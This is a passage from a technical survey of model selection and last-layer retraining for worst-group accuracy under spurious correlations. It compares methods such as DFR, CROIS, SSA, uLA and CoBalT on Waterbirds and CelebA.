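Even a small error rate in the attribute labels can badly distort the measured accuracy of a small group when a large group differs from it only in that attribute. Suppose annotators record the wrong gender for 5% of the CelebA validation images. About 144 of the 2,874 blond women would join the blond men, and 9 of the 182 blond men would leave. The group labeled as blond men would then be 45% women. Liu and colleagues' ERM model, which classified 47.2% of blond men and 89.1% of blond women correctly, would appear to score about 66% on this group. With a 1% error rate, it would appear to score 53%.

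The errors also make candidates harder to compare. At the 5% error rate, two models that differ by 10 points on real blond men and do equally well on blond women would differ by only 5.5 points on the mixed group. These calculations assume that annotators' mistakes are unrelated to the model's. If both tend to get the same faces wrong, the distortion could be larger or smaller.

Automatic labelling cannot yet reliably replace annotators. Delzer and Bender tested methods that need group labels, using both the true labels and labels from Spectral Relevance Analysis, which clusters heatmaps of the image regions that influenced a model's predictions. They found that the analysis worked poorly with complex features and with severe imbalance, and severe imbalance is when a developer most needs help finding the minority.

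Labels for a related attribute can still be useful. Sagawa and colleagues trained group DRO on CelebA with labels for wearing lipstick instead of gender, along with labels for four attributes meant as distractions (eyeglasses, smiling, a double chin and an oval face). Group DRO reached a WGA of 78.9% on the original four groups, compared with 86.7% with the gender labels and 37.8% for ERM. But this experiment tested training rather than model selection, and lipstick was a well-chosen stand-in for gender. Someone who did not suspect that gender mattered might not have thought of it.

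An attribute that nobody has labelled is a harder problem, because worst-group selection can favour a model that relies on it. If 95% of the waterbird photographs, on either background, came from an agency that prints its logo in the corner, and 5% of the landbird photographs did, a model that used only the logo would score about 95% in all four groups. It would be selected over a model that had learned to recognise the birds themselves and had a WGA of 88%. The selected model would ignore the background, as intended, but it would fail on photographs from other sources.

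Labeling more attributes reduces this risk but makes every group smaller. With $k$ two-valued attributes and two classes there are $2^{k+1}$ groups, so the five attributes in Sagawa and colleagues' experiment give 64. Splitting CelebA's 3,056 blond validation images by those attributes would give 32 groups with an average of 96 images, and the rare combinations would have far fewer. The lowest of the 64 group accuracies would then depend mostly on chance.

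One way to avoid this problem is to let the groups overlap. CivilComments pairs each of its eight identities with each class, which makes 16 groups, and a comment that mentions several identities counts in several of them. Treating the five CelebA attributes separately would make 20 groups instead of 64, most of them much larger. But a model could then fail on one combination, such as blond people with both eyeglasses and a double chin, without much effect on any of the 20 accuracies.

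## Training on the validation labels instead of selecting with them

A developer who has group labels for the 1,199 Waterbirds validation images can use them to rank finished models, as JTT does, or can train a model on those images. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that anyone with group-labelled data should use it to train a better model instead of just tuning hyperparameters. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), reached a WGA of 92.9% on Waterbirds, compared with JTT's 86.7%.

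### Deep feature reweighting

DFR relies on the fact that a network can learn the right features and still make little use of them. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network with ERM on images built like those in Waterbirds, then tested it on birds against a plain grey background. WGA was 93.7%, up from 73.8% with the original backgrounds. For a network trained without any birds on mismatched backgrounds, WGA rose from 38.4% to 94%. Both encoders had learned to tell the birds apart, but their last layers gave too much weight to the background.

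DFR therefore keeps the encoder and replaces the last layer:

1. Train a network on the training set with ERM, without group labels or early stopping.
2. Run the encoder on the validation images and save the features, which are 2,048 numbers per image for a ResNet-50.
3. Draw a group-balanced subset $B$ of the validation set, with every example from the smallest group and equally many random examples from each of the others.
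4. Fit a new last layer to this subset by logistic regression.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with different random subsets, ten times in all, and average the resulting weights.

With two classes coded as $y = \pm 1$ and features $h(x)$, step 4 chooses the weights $w$ that minimise

$$\sum_{i \in B} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i\, w \cdot h(x_i)}\right) + \lambda \lVert w \rVert_1 .$$

The second term is an $\ell_1$ penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, and it pushes many weights to exactly zero. It matters because the balanced subset of Waterbirds has 532 images (four groups of 133), far fewer than the number of features. Without the penalty, WGA fell from 92.9% to 87.7% on Waterbirds and from 88.3% to 86.0% on CelebA.

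DFR tunes only one hyperparameter, the penalty strength $\lambda$. For each of seven values, Kirichenko and colleagues fitted the last layer on half of the validation set and measured worst-group performance on the other half. They then used the best value to refit the last layer on the full validation set.

DFR can reach high worst-group accuracy (WGA) with networks that worst-group selection would discard. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks with ERM on Waterbirds, using eight combinations of settings. The networks' WGA ranged from 24.1% to 76.5%, so selecting among them could give at most 76.5%. After DFR, the range was 88.0% to 93.1%, and the network that started at 24.1% reached 88.0%.

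The last layer also does better when it learns from images that the encoder has not trained on. When Kirichenko and colleagues used a group-balanced subset of the training set instead, WGA was 90.2% on Waterbirds and 80.7% on CelebA. They attribute this to the encoder having already fitted the minority training images, which makes its features for them differ from its features for new images. To test this, they removed the minority groups from the encoder's training data but still used them to retrain the last layer. WGA rose from 80.7% to 89.0% on CelebA, even though the encoder's training data no longer included any blond men, but hardly changed on Waterbirds.

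Waterbirds is an easy test for this kind of method. Kirichenko and colleagues also fitted a last layer to the features of a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, without training its encoder on Waterbirds. This gave a WGA of 88.7%, higher than JTT's. The same procedure gave only 73.1% on CelebA.

### Retraining on an independent split

CROIS, which Nguyen and colleagues developed at about the same time as DFR, retrains the last layer with group DRO, while DFR retrains it on a balanced subset. Unlike DFR, CROIS never refits on the half of the labels kept for model selection.

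Nguyen and colleagues choose the original ERM network by its average validation accuracy because they found that networks with higher average accuracy generally had better features. Only the features matter at that stage, since CROIS replaces the last layer.

Restricting group DRO to the last layer makes it less likely to overfit small groups. In a separate experiment with training group labels, Nguyen and colleagues trained an encoder on 70% of the training set and used the other 30% for group DRO. Retraining only the last layer gave a WGA of 90.2% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA. Retraining the whole network gave 79.8% and 78.3%, even though they tuned the regularisation strength.

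In the same experiment, retraining the last layer on a group-balanced subsample reached only 81.1% on Waterbirds. DFR probably does better because it uses more data. Thirty per cent of the Waterbirds training set contains about 17 waterbirds on land, so a balanced subsample has about 68 images, compared with DFR's 532. DFR also averages over ten subsamples.

### Predicting the missing group labels

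Spread Spurious Attribute (SSA), which Nam and colleagues published in 2022, predicts the missing training group labels so that group DRO can train the whole network. Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *BARACK*, describe a general version of this approach:

1. Train a group predictor on the examples that have group labels.
2. Predict the group of every other training example, keeping the true labels where they exist.
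3. Train a classifier with group DRO, using the true and predicted labels together.

BARACK's predictor also takes the class label as an input. For an image labeled as a waterbird, it only has to predict whether the background is land or water. SSA adds semi-supervised learning, which lets its predictor also learn from images without group labels.

Even a low error rate can contaminate a small group. Suppose the predictor gets 5% of each Waterbirds group wrong. About 53 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water would be labeled as waterbirds on land, along with 53 of the 56 images that belong there. Half of the predicted group would then have matching backgrounds, and group DRO would give those images the extra weight meant for waterbirds on land.

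Sohoni and colleagues prove a bound that reflects this problem. If the predictor's error rate is at most $r$ in every group, the smallest group makes up a share $q$ of the data, and there are $n$ training examples, then with high probability the classifier's worst-group loss exceeds the best achievable by at most

$$\tilde{O}\!\left(\frac{r}{q} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{qn}}\right),$$

where $\tilde{O}$ leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. More training examples shrink the second term but not the first. On Waterbirds $1/q$ is about 86, so each percentage point of predictor error contributes about 0.86 to the first term.

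### The results beside JTT's

The table gives WGA in percent, with standard deviations over repeated runs where available.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Use of the validation group labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | All for tuning |
| DFR | 92.9 ± 0.2 | 88.3 ± 1.1 | Half for fitting and half for tuning, then all for a final fit |
| SSA | 89.0 ± 0.6 | 89.8 ± 1.3 | For both fitting and tuning |
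| CROIS | 90.9 ± 0.1 | 88.5 ± 0.9 | Half for fitting, half for tuning |

All four methods use the same group labels, those of the official validation set. The three that train on these labels beat JTT by 2 to 6 points on Waterbirds and by 7 to 9 on CelebA. Nguyen and colleagues' main comparison lists JTT at 88.1% on CelebA, which would almost eliminate the difference there, but this looks like a misprint. Liu and colleagues reported 81.1%, and Nguyen and colleagues' results for smaller validation sets agree with that figure.

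The advantage is smaller on the text datasets. The three methods beat JTT by 2 to 5 points on MultiNLI and by no more than 1 point on CivilComments.

These results do not show which of the three methods is best. The CelebA test set has 180 blond men, so the 1.5-point difference between DFR and SSA amounts to about three men.

Some of the gain on Waterbirds may come from the extra images rather than their group labels, since LaBonte and colleagues improved ERM on Waterbirds just by adding validation images to its training data. Doing the same on CelebA made almost no difference, so results on CelebA are better evidence for the value of the group labels.

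BARACK's label budget is different. Sohoni and colleagues used group labels for 1% to 33% of the training points, plus an equally large labelled part of the validation set for choosing both the predictor and the final classifier. The total exceeds the size of the official validation set once more than about 6% of the training points are labelled on CelebA, or 12.5% on Waterbirds. They report that BARACK beat every baseline that used no group information on four image datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA, and came close to group DRO with full labels. Because the budgets differ, these results do not show that BARACK uses a given number of labels better than JTT does.

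### 89.0% on Waterbirds without group labels

When Yang and colleagues ran their benchmark with no group labels in either the training or the validation set, DFR scored 89.0% on Waterbirds, which looks too high. Classifier retraining (CRT), which also keeps the encoder but retrains the last layer on the training set with balanced classes, scored 76.3%.

Yang and colleagues describe DFR as retraining the last layer on a balanced validation set with group annotations. When group labels are missing, the group-balancing methods in this benchmark use classes instead, so DFR presumably still retrained on the validation set but balanced only the classes.

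On Waterbirds, balancing the classes would also balance the groups, because the official validation set already splits each bird type evenly between the backgrounds. Drawing 266 birds of each type would give about 133 images in every group without using group labels. In the CelebA validation set, however, only 6% of the blond people are men. Balancing hair colour would leave that percentage unchanged, so gender would still help to predict hair colour.

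The results on the two datasets fit this explanation. Removing the validation group labels did not lower DFR's WGA on Waterbirds, where the images were already balanced, but lowered it from 86.3% to 73.7% on CelebA. DFR's lead over CRT was also much smaller on CelebA, at 4.1 points.

Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer on Waterbirds once with training images and once with validation images, drawing equally often from each group. WGA was 76.5% with the training images and 89.2% with the validation images, almost the same as the benchmark figures for CRT and DFR respectively. The match is partly luck, because these runs used group labels, but the experiment shows that changing the images can produce a gap of this size.

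This explanation is an inference, and DFR and CRT may also have differed in other ways, such as regularisation. Repeating the experiment with a validation set in which 95% of the backgrounds match the birds would test the explanation. If it is right, DFR's score should fall sharply.

### Tuning by gradient

The methods above still tune hyperparameters by trying several values and comparing the results. *Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (Shen, Lin and Wang, 2026) instead adjusts them by gradient steps on the validation loss. Bilevel optimisation means solving one optimisation problem inside another.

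Their simplest version starts from group DRO with a robustness parameter $\eta$. Write the classifier as an encoder with parameters $\theta$ followed by a last layer $W$. For given values of $\theta$ and $\eta$, the inner problem fits the last layer to the training set:

$$\min_{W} \max_{q} \; \sum_{g} q_g L_g^{\text{train}}(W;\theta) \;-\; \frac{\eta}{2} \sum_g \Big(q_g - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\Big)^2 \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert W \rVert^2 .$$

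The group weights $q_g$ are non-negative and sum to one. A large $\eta$ keeps them nearly equal, while $\eta = 0$ lets all the weight go to the worst group. The outer problem then looks for the encoder and the value of $\eta$ that give the lowest worst-group loss on the validation set:

$$\min_{\theta,\; \eta \ge 0} \; \max_{g} \; L_g^{\text{val}}\big(W^\star(\theta, \eta);\theta\big) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \lVert \theta \rVert^2 ,$$

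where $W^\star(\theta, \eta)$ is the last layer that solves the inner problem.

The outer problem fits the encoder as well as $\eta$, and the encoder may have millions of parameters, so the validation labels become training labels. Fitting $\eta$ alone would be a finer version of ordinary model selection. The arrangement is the reverse of DFR's, in which the encoder learns from the training set and the last layer from the validation set.

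Solving the inner problem completely after every change to the encoder would be slow, so Shen and colleagues instead measure how far the current last layer and group weights are from solving it. They take the inner objective under the worst group weights for the current last layer and subtract its value under the best last layer for the current group weights. The difference is zero only at a solution, so they add it to the outer objective as a penalty and optimise the encoder, last layer and group weights together.

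The same approach can tune quantities that would be impractical to search by hand. In another version, each group has a radius that limits how far an adversary may shift the features of that group's examples during training. Trying every combination of ten radii for four groups would mean training 10,000 models. Earlier work avoided this by tuning a single number and deriving each group's radius from the group's size.

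A third version, by Shen and colleagues, is for training sets in which few examples have group labels. Like BARACK, it uses a group predictor to give each unlabelled example a probability of belonging to each group. BARACK trains its predictor to identify groups correctly, whereas this version trains it to lower the final classifier's worst-group validation loss. The predictor therefore does not need to be accurate, but a penalty keeps its predicted group proportions close to those among the labelled training examples.

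Shen and colleagues prove that their approach generalises about as well as an exhaustive grid search. They also report significant gains in worst-group prediction, with and without training group labels. Their tests change the kinds of examples within each group as well as the group proportions, so the results are not directly comparable with those in the table above.

### Labels for fitting and labels for choosing

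Validation examples are no longer a fair test of a model that has trained on them. With 2,048 features and 532 images, a linear last layer can generally classify every image correctly if the penalty is weak enough. Its WGA on those images would then be 100% however badly it did on new ones, so choosing $\lambda$ by that score would favour too weak a penalty.

Ordinary selection also biases the selected model's validation score upwards, but much less than training on the validation labels does. JTT uses those labels to choose among at most a few thousand candidates. A last layer with 2,048 weights would have $2^{2048}$ possible settings even if each weight could take only two values. In the union bound from the previous section, the logarithm of the number of candidates would rise from about 7 for 900 checkpoints to about 1,420 for these layers.

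Holding back half of the labels restores a fair comparison but makes it noisier. With about 66 waterbirds on land for tuning instead of 133, the standard error at 85% accuracy rises from 3.1 points to 4.4. The extra noise is tolerable for DFR because it compares only seven penalty strengths, and most of the resulting models are good. DFR's final fit uses the full validation set, which leaves no labels to check the finished model. Kirichenko and colleagues have to assume that the penalty strength they chose with half of the data also suits the full set.

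The bilevel method has the same problem on a larger scale. It trains the encoder on the validation loss, so that loss is not a fair basis for choosing what the optimisation leaves open, such as the regularisation strength $\lambda$ or when to stop. Those choices need another set of group-labelled examples.

Even so, splitting a very small set of labels between training and selection can work better than using all of them for selection. With a twentieth of the Waterbirds validation labels, CROIS, after some extra tuning, scored nearly 12 points higher than JTT. Each half of that set would contain only three or four waterbirds on land, too few to rank models reliably. CROIS probably did well because retraining the last layer had already made most of its candidate models acceptable.

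## Selecting a model without group labels

A developer without group labels needs a way other than worst-group accuracy to rank checkpoints and hyperparameter settings. Average accuracy is a poor guide when the validation set has the same spurious correlation as the training set. The developer can instead score models by their accuracy on each class, guess which group each example belongs to, or use a training method that requires less model selection.

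### Worst-class accuracy

Worst-class selection is worst-group selection with classes in place of groups. If $V_y$ is the set of validation examples in class $y$, the rule keeps the candidate with the highest value of

$$\min_{y} \; \mathrm{Acc}(f_c, V_y).$$

Yang and colleagues tested this rule and 13 other early-stopping rules that need no group labels. For each rule, they compared the test WGA of the checkpoint it selected with that of the best checkpoint. The table gives the average shortfall, in points of WGA, for four of the rules. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the class accuracies, and the class-gap rule picks the checkpoint with the smallest difference between class accuracies.

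| Dataset | Worst-class accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Class gap | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.8 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 7.2 |
| CelebA | 5.0 | 4.4 | 6.1 | 18.6 |
| MultiNLI | 1.9 | 3.7 | 5.7 | 3.7 |
| CivilComments | 3.2 | 3.5 | 4.1 | 13.7 |
| CheXpert | 0.4 | 1.3 | 1.9 | 30.9 |
| CXRMultisite | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 8.2 |
| NICO++ | 5.3 | 7.0 | 27.2 | 7.1 |
| **Mean of all 12 datasets** | 2.4 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 10.2 |

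Worst-class accuracy did best, or tied for best, on every dataset except CelebA and CXRMultisite, a set of chest X-rays from two sources. On the six datasets featured in the paper's main text, selecting by worst-class accuracy lost an average of 1.8 points, compared with 15.0 for selecting by overall accuracy. Those six include the four on which overall accuracy did worst, so the results for all 12 are a fairer summary.

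The averages also don't show how much the results varied. On CelebA the mean loss was 5.0 points, with a standard deviation of 6.3. Loss is measured against the best checkpoint and so can't be negative, which means that with a spread this wide, some models lost far more than 5 points.

Some of the loss would remain even with group labels. The best checkpoint in this comparison is the one with the highest WGA on the test set, and selecting by WGA on a validation set would sometimes also choose a different checkpoint.

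Choosing hyperparameters as well as the stopping time is a harder test. Yang and colleagues report that replacing worst-group selection with worst-class selection lowered WGA by less than 2 points on average across all their methods. But some methods that rely on tuning lost much more. The table gives mean WGA over Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments.

| Method | Worst-group selection | Worst-class selection |
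|---|---|---|
| ERM | 64.9 | 64.1 |
| JTT | 67.4 | 58.9 |
| CVaR DRO | 67.4 | 61.7 |
| LfF | 60.4 | 56.9 |

JTT went from beating ERM to trailing it by 5.2 points. More than half of its drop came from CelebA, where it fell from 66.0% (with a standard deviation of 11.9) to 48.3%. It also lost 13 points on CivilComments. Worst-class selection therefore works well for ERM but not for JTT.

### Why class accuracy can reveal a failing group

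A class's accuracy is a weighted average of its groups' accuracies. If a model does badly on a whole class, its worst group is probably in that class, and raising the class's accuracy will usually raise the group's.

Selecting by worst-class accuracy improved most on selecting by overall accuracy in two medical datasets, CheXpert and MIMICNotes. In both, the attribute and the class are almost unrelated by Yang and colleagues' measure. One class is rare, and models that neglect it do badly on all of its groups. In ImageNetBG and Living17, the images have no attribute labels, so the worst group is presumably just the worst class, in which case worst-class accuracy is the same as worst-group accuracy.

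Spurious correlations make it harder to select a model without group labels. Worst-class selection lost an average of about 3.6 points on the four datasets where Yang and colleagues identify a spurious correlation (Waterbirds, CelebA, MetaShift and CXRMultisite), and 1.8 points on the other eight.

On CelebA, blond men are 6% of the blond people in the validation set. If two models do equally well on blond women but differ by 40 points on blond men, their accuracy on the blond class differs by 2.4 points. Selecting by worst-class accuracy still helps because ERM tends to do poorly on the rare blond class, and a model that labels people blond more readily will correctly label more blond men as well as more blond women.

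In the official Waterbirds validation set, half of the waterbirds are on land, so a 40-point difference in accuracy on that group changes waterbird accuracy by 20 points. With the training set's mix, the change would be only 2 points. The small loss on Waterbirds is therefore weak evidence that the rule would work on an ordinary validation set.

### A failure that class accuracy cannot reveal

Suppose a validation set has 1,000 cats, 950 indoors and 50 outdoors, and 1,000 dogs, 50 indoors and 950 outdoors. Model A relies heavily on the setting, while model B recognises the animals.

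| | Cats indoors (950) | Cats outdoors (50) | Dogs outdoors (950) | Dogs indoors (50) | Worst class | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 98% | 30% | 98% | 30% | 94.6% | 30% |
| Model B | 92% | 92% | 92% | 92% | 92.0% | 92% |

Worst-class selection picks model A. Each model has the same accuracy on both classes, so its worst-class accuracy equals its average accuracy. Balancing the classes cannot help because they are already balanced. The rule would select model B only if the minority made up more than 6/68 (about 9%) of each class.

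The class-gap rule can't separate the models either, since both have a gap of zero. It can also select a model that is equally bad at every class. This may explain its 27-point loss on NICO++, which has 60 classes.

### Worst-class selection in a newer method

Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) select models by worst-class accuracy in *Improving Group Robustness on Spurious Correlation via Evidential Alignment*. They retrain a network's last layer on half of the validation set, drawing equally from each class and weighting misclassified examples by the network's uncertainty about them. They use the other half for model selection. They report a worst-group accuracy of 92.2% on Waterbirds and 84.4% on CelebA.

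The balanced backgrounds probably helped the method on Waterbirds, as they seem to have helped DFR when Yang and colleagues ran it without group labels. CelebA lacks this advantage, but the method still did about as well there as SELF, which uses group labels for selection and scored 83.9%.

Ye and colleagues tried selecting models by average, worst-class and worst-group accuracy. They say they used worst-class accuracy for fair comparisons where group labels are unavailable. They also plot how two regularisation settings affect worst-group accuracy on CelebA, which a developer could not do without group labels, and note that the best value of one setting depends on the dataset.

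The same paper compares selection with and without group labels for BAM, an earlier method that upweights the mistakes of a deliberately biased model. BAM scored 71.2% on MultiNLI and 79.3% on CivilComments with group labels for selection, and 70.8% and 79.3% with the class-gap rule, so the group labels added almost nothing on these two datasets.

### Groups inferred from a biased model

JTT uses a biased network's mistakes in place of training group labels, and Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, extend the idea to validation. Their method, uLA, works as follows:

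1. Pretrain an encoder by self-supervised learning, which uses images without class labels. For Waterbirds, they instead start from a network pretrained on ImageNet.
2. Freeze the encoder and train a linear last layer to predict the class. This gives a biased model $h$.
3. Sort the validation examples by their true class and by the class that $h$ predicts.
4. Score each candidate on every one of the resulting sets.

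With $K$ classes there are up to $K^2$ sets,

$$S_{y,b} = \{(x_i, y_i) \in V : y_i = y \text{ and } h(x_i) = b\},$$

and the score is either the average accuracy over the sets,

$$\frac{1}{K^2} \sum_{y,b} \mathrm{Acc}(f_c, S_{y,b}),$$

or the lowest, $\min_{y,b} \mathrm{Acc}(f_c, S_{y,b})$. Tsirigotis and colleagues use the lowest for Waterbirds and CelebA because they found it more suitable for tasks with few classes.

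If $h$ used only the background, the four sets on Waterbirds would be exactly the four groups. A real biased model gives a rougher division. If $h$ made mistakes on the CelebA validation set at the same rates as Liu and colleagues' ERM model in testing, it would label about 96 blond men and 313 blond women as not blond. Men would make up 23% of this set, compared with 6% of all blond people, so they would affect accuracy on this set more than they affect class accuracy. Accuracy on the set would still depend mostly on women whose hair colour is hard to judge.

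The division stops being useful if the biased model is too accurate. If it makes no mistakes, each $S_{y,y}$ contains the whole of class $y$ and every other set is empty, so the lowest accuracy is just worst-class accuracy. Tsirigotis and colleagues warn that a network trained end to end may fit the training set completely, so they limit the biased model to a linear layer on frozen features.

They tested this choice on a version of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, in which 99% of the training images in each class share a typical kind of corruption. Across many hyperparameter settings, the correlation between the validation score and group-balanced test accuracy was 0.82 with the self-supervised encoder and 0.69 with a biased model trained end to end. The 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly.

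uLA reached a WGA of 86.1% on Waterbirds and 86.5% on CelebA. The final network's training also uses the biased model, through an adjustment that discourages it from relearning what the biased model already predicts. This creates a risk that the method cannot detect. If the biased model does not use the attribute that matters, training will not correct for that attribute and the validation score will not reveal the omission.

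The same score is also used to choose how long to train the biased model. If each setting is scored with its own biased model, the scores are not strictly comparable, because a biased model whose mistakes have little to do with the attribute may produce sets that are easier to classify.

Tsirigotis and colleagues tuned their main results without group labels. But they used group labels for model selection in an experiment comparing training methods, so that they could include a method that uses full group labels.

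Bardenhagen, Tifrea and Yang had proposed a similar scheme in 2021, with an early-stopped network as the biased model. In Tsirigotis and colleagues' comparison, it reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.5% on Waterbirds and 78.9% on CelebA. ERM tuned with validation group labels, from the same 2021 paper, reached 86.7% and 77.8%. On CelebA, the scheme did about as well as tuning with group labels, but on Waterbirds it did worse. The developer must also decide when to stop training the biased network, which is the same difficulty as choosing $T$ in JTT.

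XRM, which Pezeshki and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains two networks on separate halves of the training data. Each network then classifies the half it has not seen, and its confident mistakes indicate which examples break the spurious correlation. Using unseen examples prevents memorisation from masking a network's bias. Arefin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsupervised Concept Discovery Mitigates Spurious Correlations*, list XRM's worst-group accuracy as 86.1% on Waterbirds and 89.8% on CelebA. They caution that XRM assumes the networks will learn the spurious correlation, and could do harm where the networks don't.

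### Groups inferred from parts of the image

Arefin and colleagues' own method, CoBalT, rebalances the training data without relying on a classifier's mistakes. It first learns, without labels, to divide each image into up to four regions and match each region to an entry in a small dictionary of visual concepts. In Waterbirds, some of these concepts correspond to trees or water. It then trains a classifier on images sampled by picking a concept at random and favouring whichever class is rarer among the images with that concept.

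For validation, each combination of class and concept is an inferred group. Eight concepts and two classes would give 16 groups, which overlap because an image can contain several concepts. Arefin and colleagues used three rules for stopping training, which allows a rare direct test of inferred groups against human labels. The table gives worst-group accuracy (WGA) on the test set, with standard deviations. The coloured digits are handwritten numerals in five classes, each with a typical colour.

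| Stopping rule | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst group, human labels | 90.6 ± 0.7 | 88.0 ± 2.5 | 79.0 ± 4.3 |
| Worst inferred group | 89.0 ± 1.6 | 89.2 ± 1.2 | 73.5 ± 2.1 |
| Average accuracy | 90.6 ± 0.7 | 81.1 ± 2.7 | 74.5 ± 2.0 |

Selecting models by inferred groups clearly helped only on CelebA, where it did 8 points better than selecting by average accuracy and about as well as selecting with human labels. On Waterbirds, selecting by average accuracy did as well as using human labels, as one would expect with balanced backgrounds. On the digits, using inferred groups was no better than using average accuracy.

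The method's success on CelebA is surprising. Arefin and colleagues say the method relies on concepts occupying separate regions of the image, and gender has no region of its own in a photograph of a face. They suspect this reliance limits the method's benefit on CelebA and the digits.

They also compare CoBalT on CelebA with other methods selected without group labels:

| Method | Selected by | WGA on CelebA |
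|---|---|---|
| LfF | Average accuracy | 24.4 |
| CVaR DRO | Average accuracy | 36.1 |
| JTT | Average accuracy | 40.6 |
| ERM | Average accuracy | 47.7 |
| DivDis | Average accuracy | 55.0 |
| MaskTune | No validation procedure | 78.0 |
| CoBalT | Average accuracy | 81.1 |
| CoBalT | Worst inferred group | 89.2 |

DivDis trains classifiers to disagree with one another, and MaskTune covers the parts of each image that most influenced a trained network, then fine-tunes the network. Liu and colleagues reported the results for LfF, CVaR DRO and JTT in 2021, so these results are not new evidence of how badly average-accuracy selection can fail. The fair comparison with them is CoBalT's 81.1%, which also uses selection by average accuracy and is still twice JTT's score.

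The original table also pairs these scores with average accuracies that seem to belong to different models. For example, its 88.0% average for JTT is the figure Liu and colleagues reported for the model they selected with group labels.

CoBalT is less independent of group labels than its stopping rule suggests. Its WGA on CelebA was 74.4% with four concepts in the dictionary and 88.3% with eight, and Arefin and colleagues give no rule for choosing the number without measuring WGA. They train the CelebA classifier with a learning rate of 0.0001, a weight decay of 0.1 and batches of 128, the same values that Idrissi and colleagues had found for ERM on CelebA by searching with validation group labels. The match may be a coincidence, but a developer with a new dataset would have no earlier search to draw on.

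### Groups inferred from the model's own routing

*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* proposes neural classification trees, which make the inferred groups part of the classifier. The network first trains for one to three epochs. Each training example then goes to the "easy" branch of its class if the network classified it correctly, and to the "hard" branch if not. The network continues training to predict the class and branch together, and may split each branch again.

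The validation score, pseudo-WGA, is the lowest accuracy of any branch when examples are sorted by the branch the network predicts for them. Each branch belongs to one class, so its accuracy is the share of examples sent there that belong to that class, which is a precision. WGA instead measures the share of a group's members that the model classifies correctly. Yang and colleagues found that models with higher WGA tended to have lower worst-case precision, so it is far from obvious that pseudo-WGA should track WGA.

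Pseudo-WGA tracked true WGA well on most datasets. Their rank correlation during training was 0.92 on CelebA, 0.90 on coloured digits, 0.87 on Waterbirds and 0.71 on a set of skin-lesion photographs. It was only 0.43 on UMNIST, where the task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9 and the minority group is a small number of eights. ERM already had a WGA of 93.9% there, so the first network classified many of the eights correctly and sent them to the easy branch. The selected models still reached 93.7%. The score is therefore least reliable where the spurious correlation is weakest, but a poor choice of model also lowers WGA least in that case.

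These correlations are measured across checkpoints during training. Both quantities tend to rise as a network learns, which would produce some correlation by itself. The method also uses pseudo-WGA to choose among 50 to 100 hyperparameter settings per dataset, where each candidate defines the groups on which it is scored. A high correlation across checkpoints does not guarantee that pseudo-WGA ranks these candidates well.

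Pseudo-WGA also decides how many times to split the branches. A further split survives only if the score stays within

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p^\star(1-p^\star)}{n_{\text{worst}}}}$$

of the best score so far, $p^\star$, where $n_{\text{worst}}$ is the number of validation examples in the worst branch. On CelebA, a second split lowered average pseudo-WGA from 70.2% to 65.7%, and the rule rejected it in four of five runs. True WGA fell as well, from 86.1% to 82.0%. The score was about 16 points too low as an estimate of WGA, but it ranked the two options correctly.

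The main results used no group labels for tuning. In separate experiments on the method's components, the better of the two depths was chosen by test performance, so those results are somewhat optimistic.

### The label-free results side by side

The table collects WGA for methods selected without group labels, with JTT selected by worst-group accuracy for reference.

| Method | Selection | Waterbirds | CelebA |
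|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | Validation group labels | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| Ye and colleagues' method | Worst class | 92.2 | 84.4 |
| Bardenhagen and colleagues' scheme | Biased model's predictions | 78.5 | 78.9 |
| uLA | Biased model's predictions | 86.1 | 86.5 |
| CoBalT | Inferred concepts | 89.0 | 89.2 |
| Neural classification trees | Pseudo-WGA | 88.0 | 86.1 |
| GEORGE | Worst cluster | 76.2 | 53.7 |

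GEORGE (2020) clusters the features of an ERM network, trains group DRO on the clusters and selects the checkpoint with the best worst-cluster accuracy. Its result on CelebA shows that inferred groups can work badly when they do not match the real ones.

Four of the label-free methods beat JTT on CelebA, but they also train differently, so their results do not show that their selection rules are as good as group labels. Most would probably improve somewhat if their developers selected models with real group labels. CoBalT's comparison of three stopping rules is better evidence because only the rule changes.

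Published tables do not always make clear which results used group labels. Ye and colleagues list LfF's 78.0% on Waterbirds and 77.2% on CelebA as using none, but Liu and colleagues obtained those scores by tuning LfF with validation group labels. Tsirigotis and colleagues list ERM's 72.6% and 47.2% as using none, although Liu and colleagues had tuned ERM for worst-group accuracy. Arefin and colleagues mark GEORGE as using validation group labels, but *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* describes it as using none at any stage.

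### Methods with less to select

Another approach is to remove the hyperparameters that need tuning. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues designed Targeted Augmentations for Bias Mitigation (TAB) to have none of its own:

1. Train a helper network with ERM and record the loss of every training example at every epoch.
2. Within each class, cluster the examples into two sets according to their loss histories.
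3. Repeat examples from the smaller set until it is as large as the other.
4. Train a new network from scratch on the enlarged training set.

JTT uses the first network's mistakes at a single point in training, $T$, so $T$ must be chosen well. TAB instead splits the examples into two sets using their loss history over the whole of training, since examples that break the spurious correlation tend to keep a high loss for longer. The relative sizes of the two sets determine how often to repeat each example, so TAB doesn't need JTT's upweighting factor.

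If the clustering were perfect on Waterbirds, TAB would repeat each landbird on water and each waterbird on land about 19 times. Each bird type would then be split evenly between the two backgrounds, but landbirds would still outnumber waterbirds by more than three to one.

TAB assumes that every class contains one majority and one minority. CelebA's non-blond class has roughly equal numbers of women and men, so it has no gender minority to find. The clustering will still split the class in two, and the smaller cluster may consist of unusual or wrongly labelled photographs, which TAB would then repeat.

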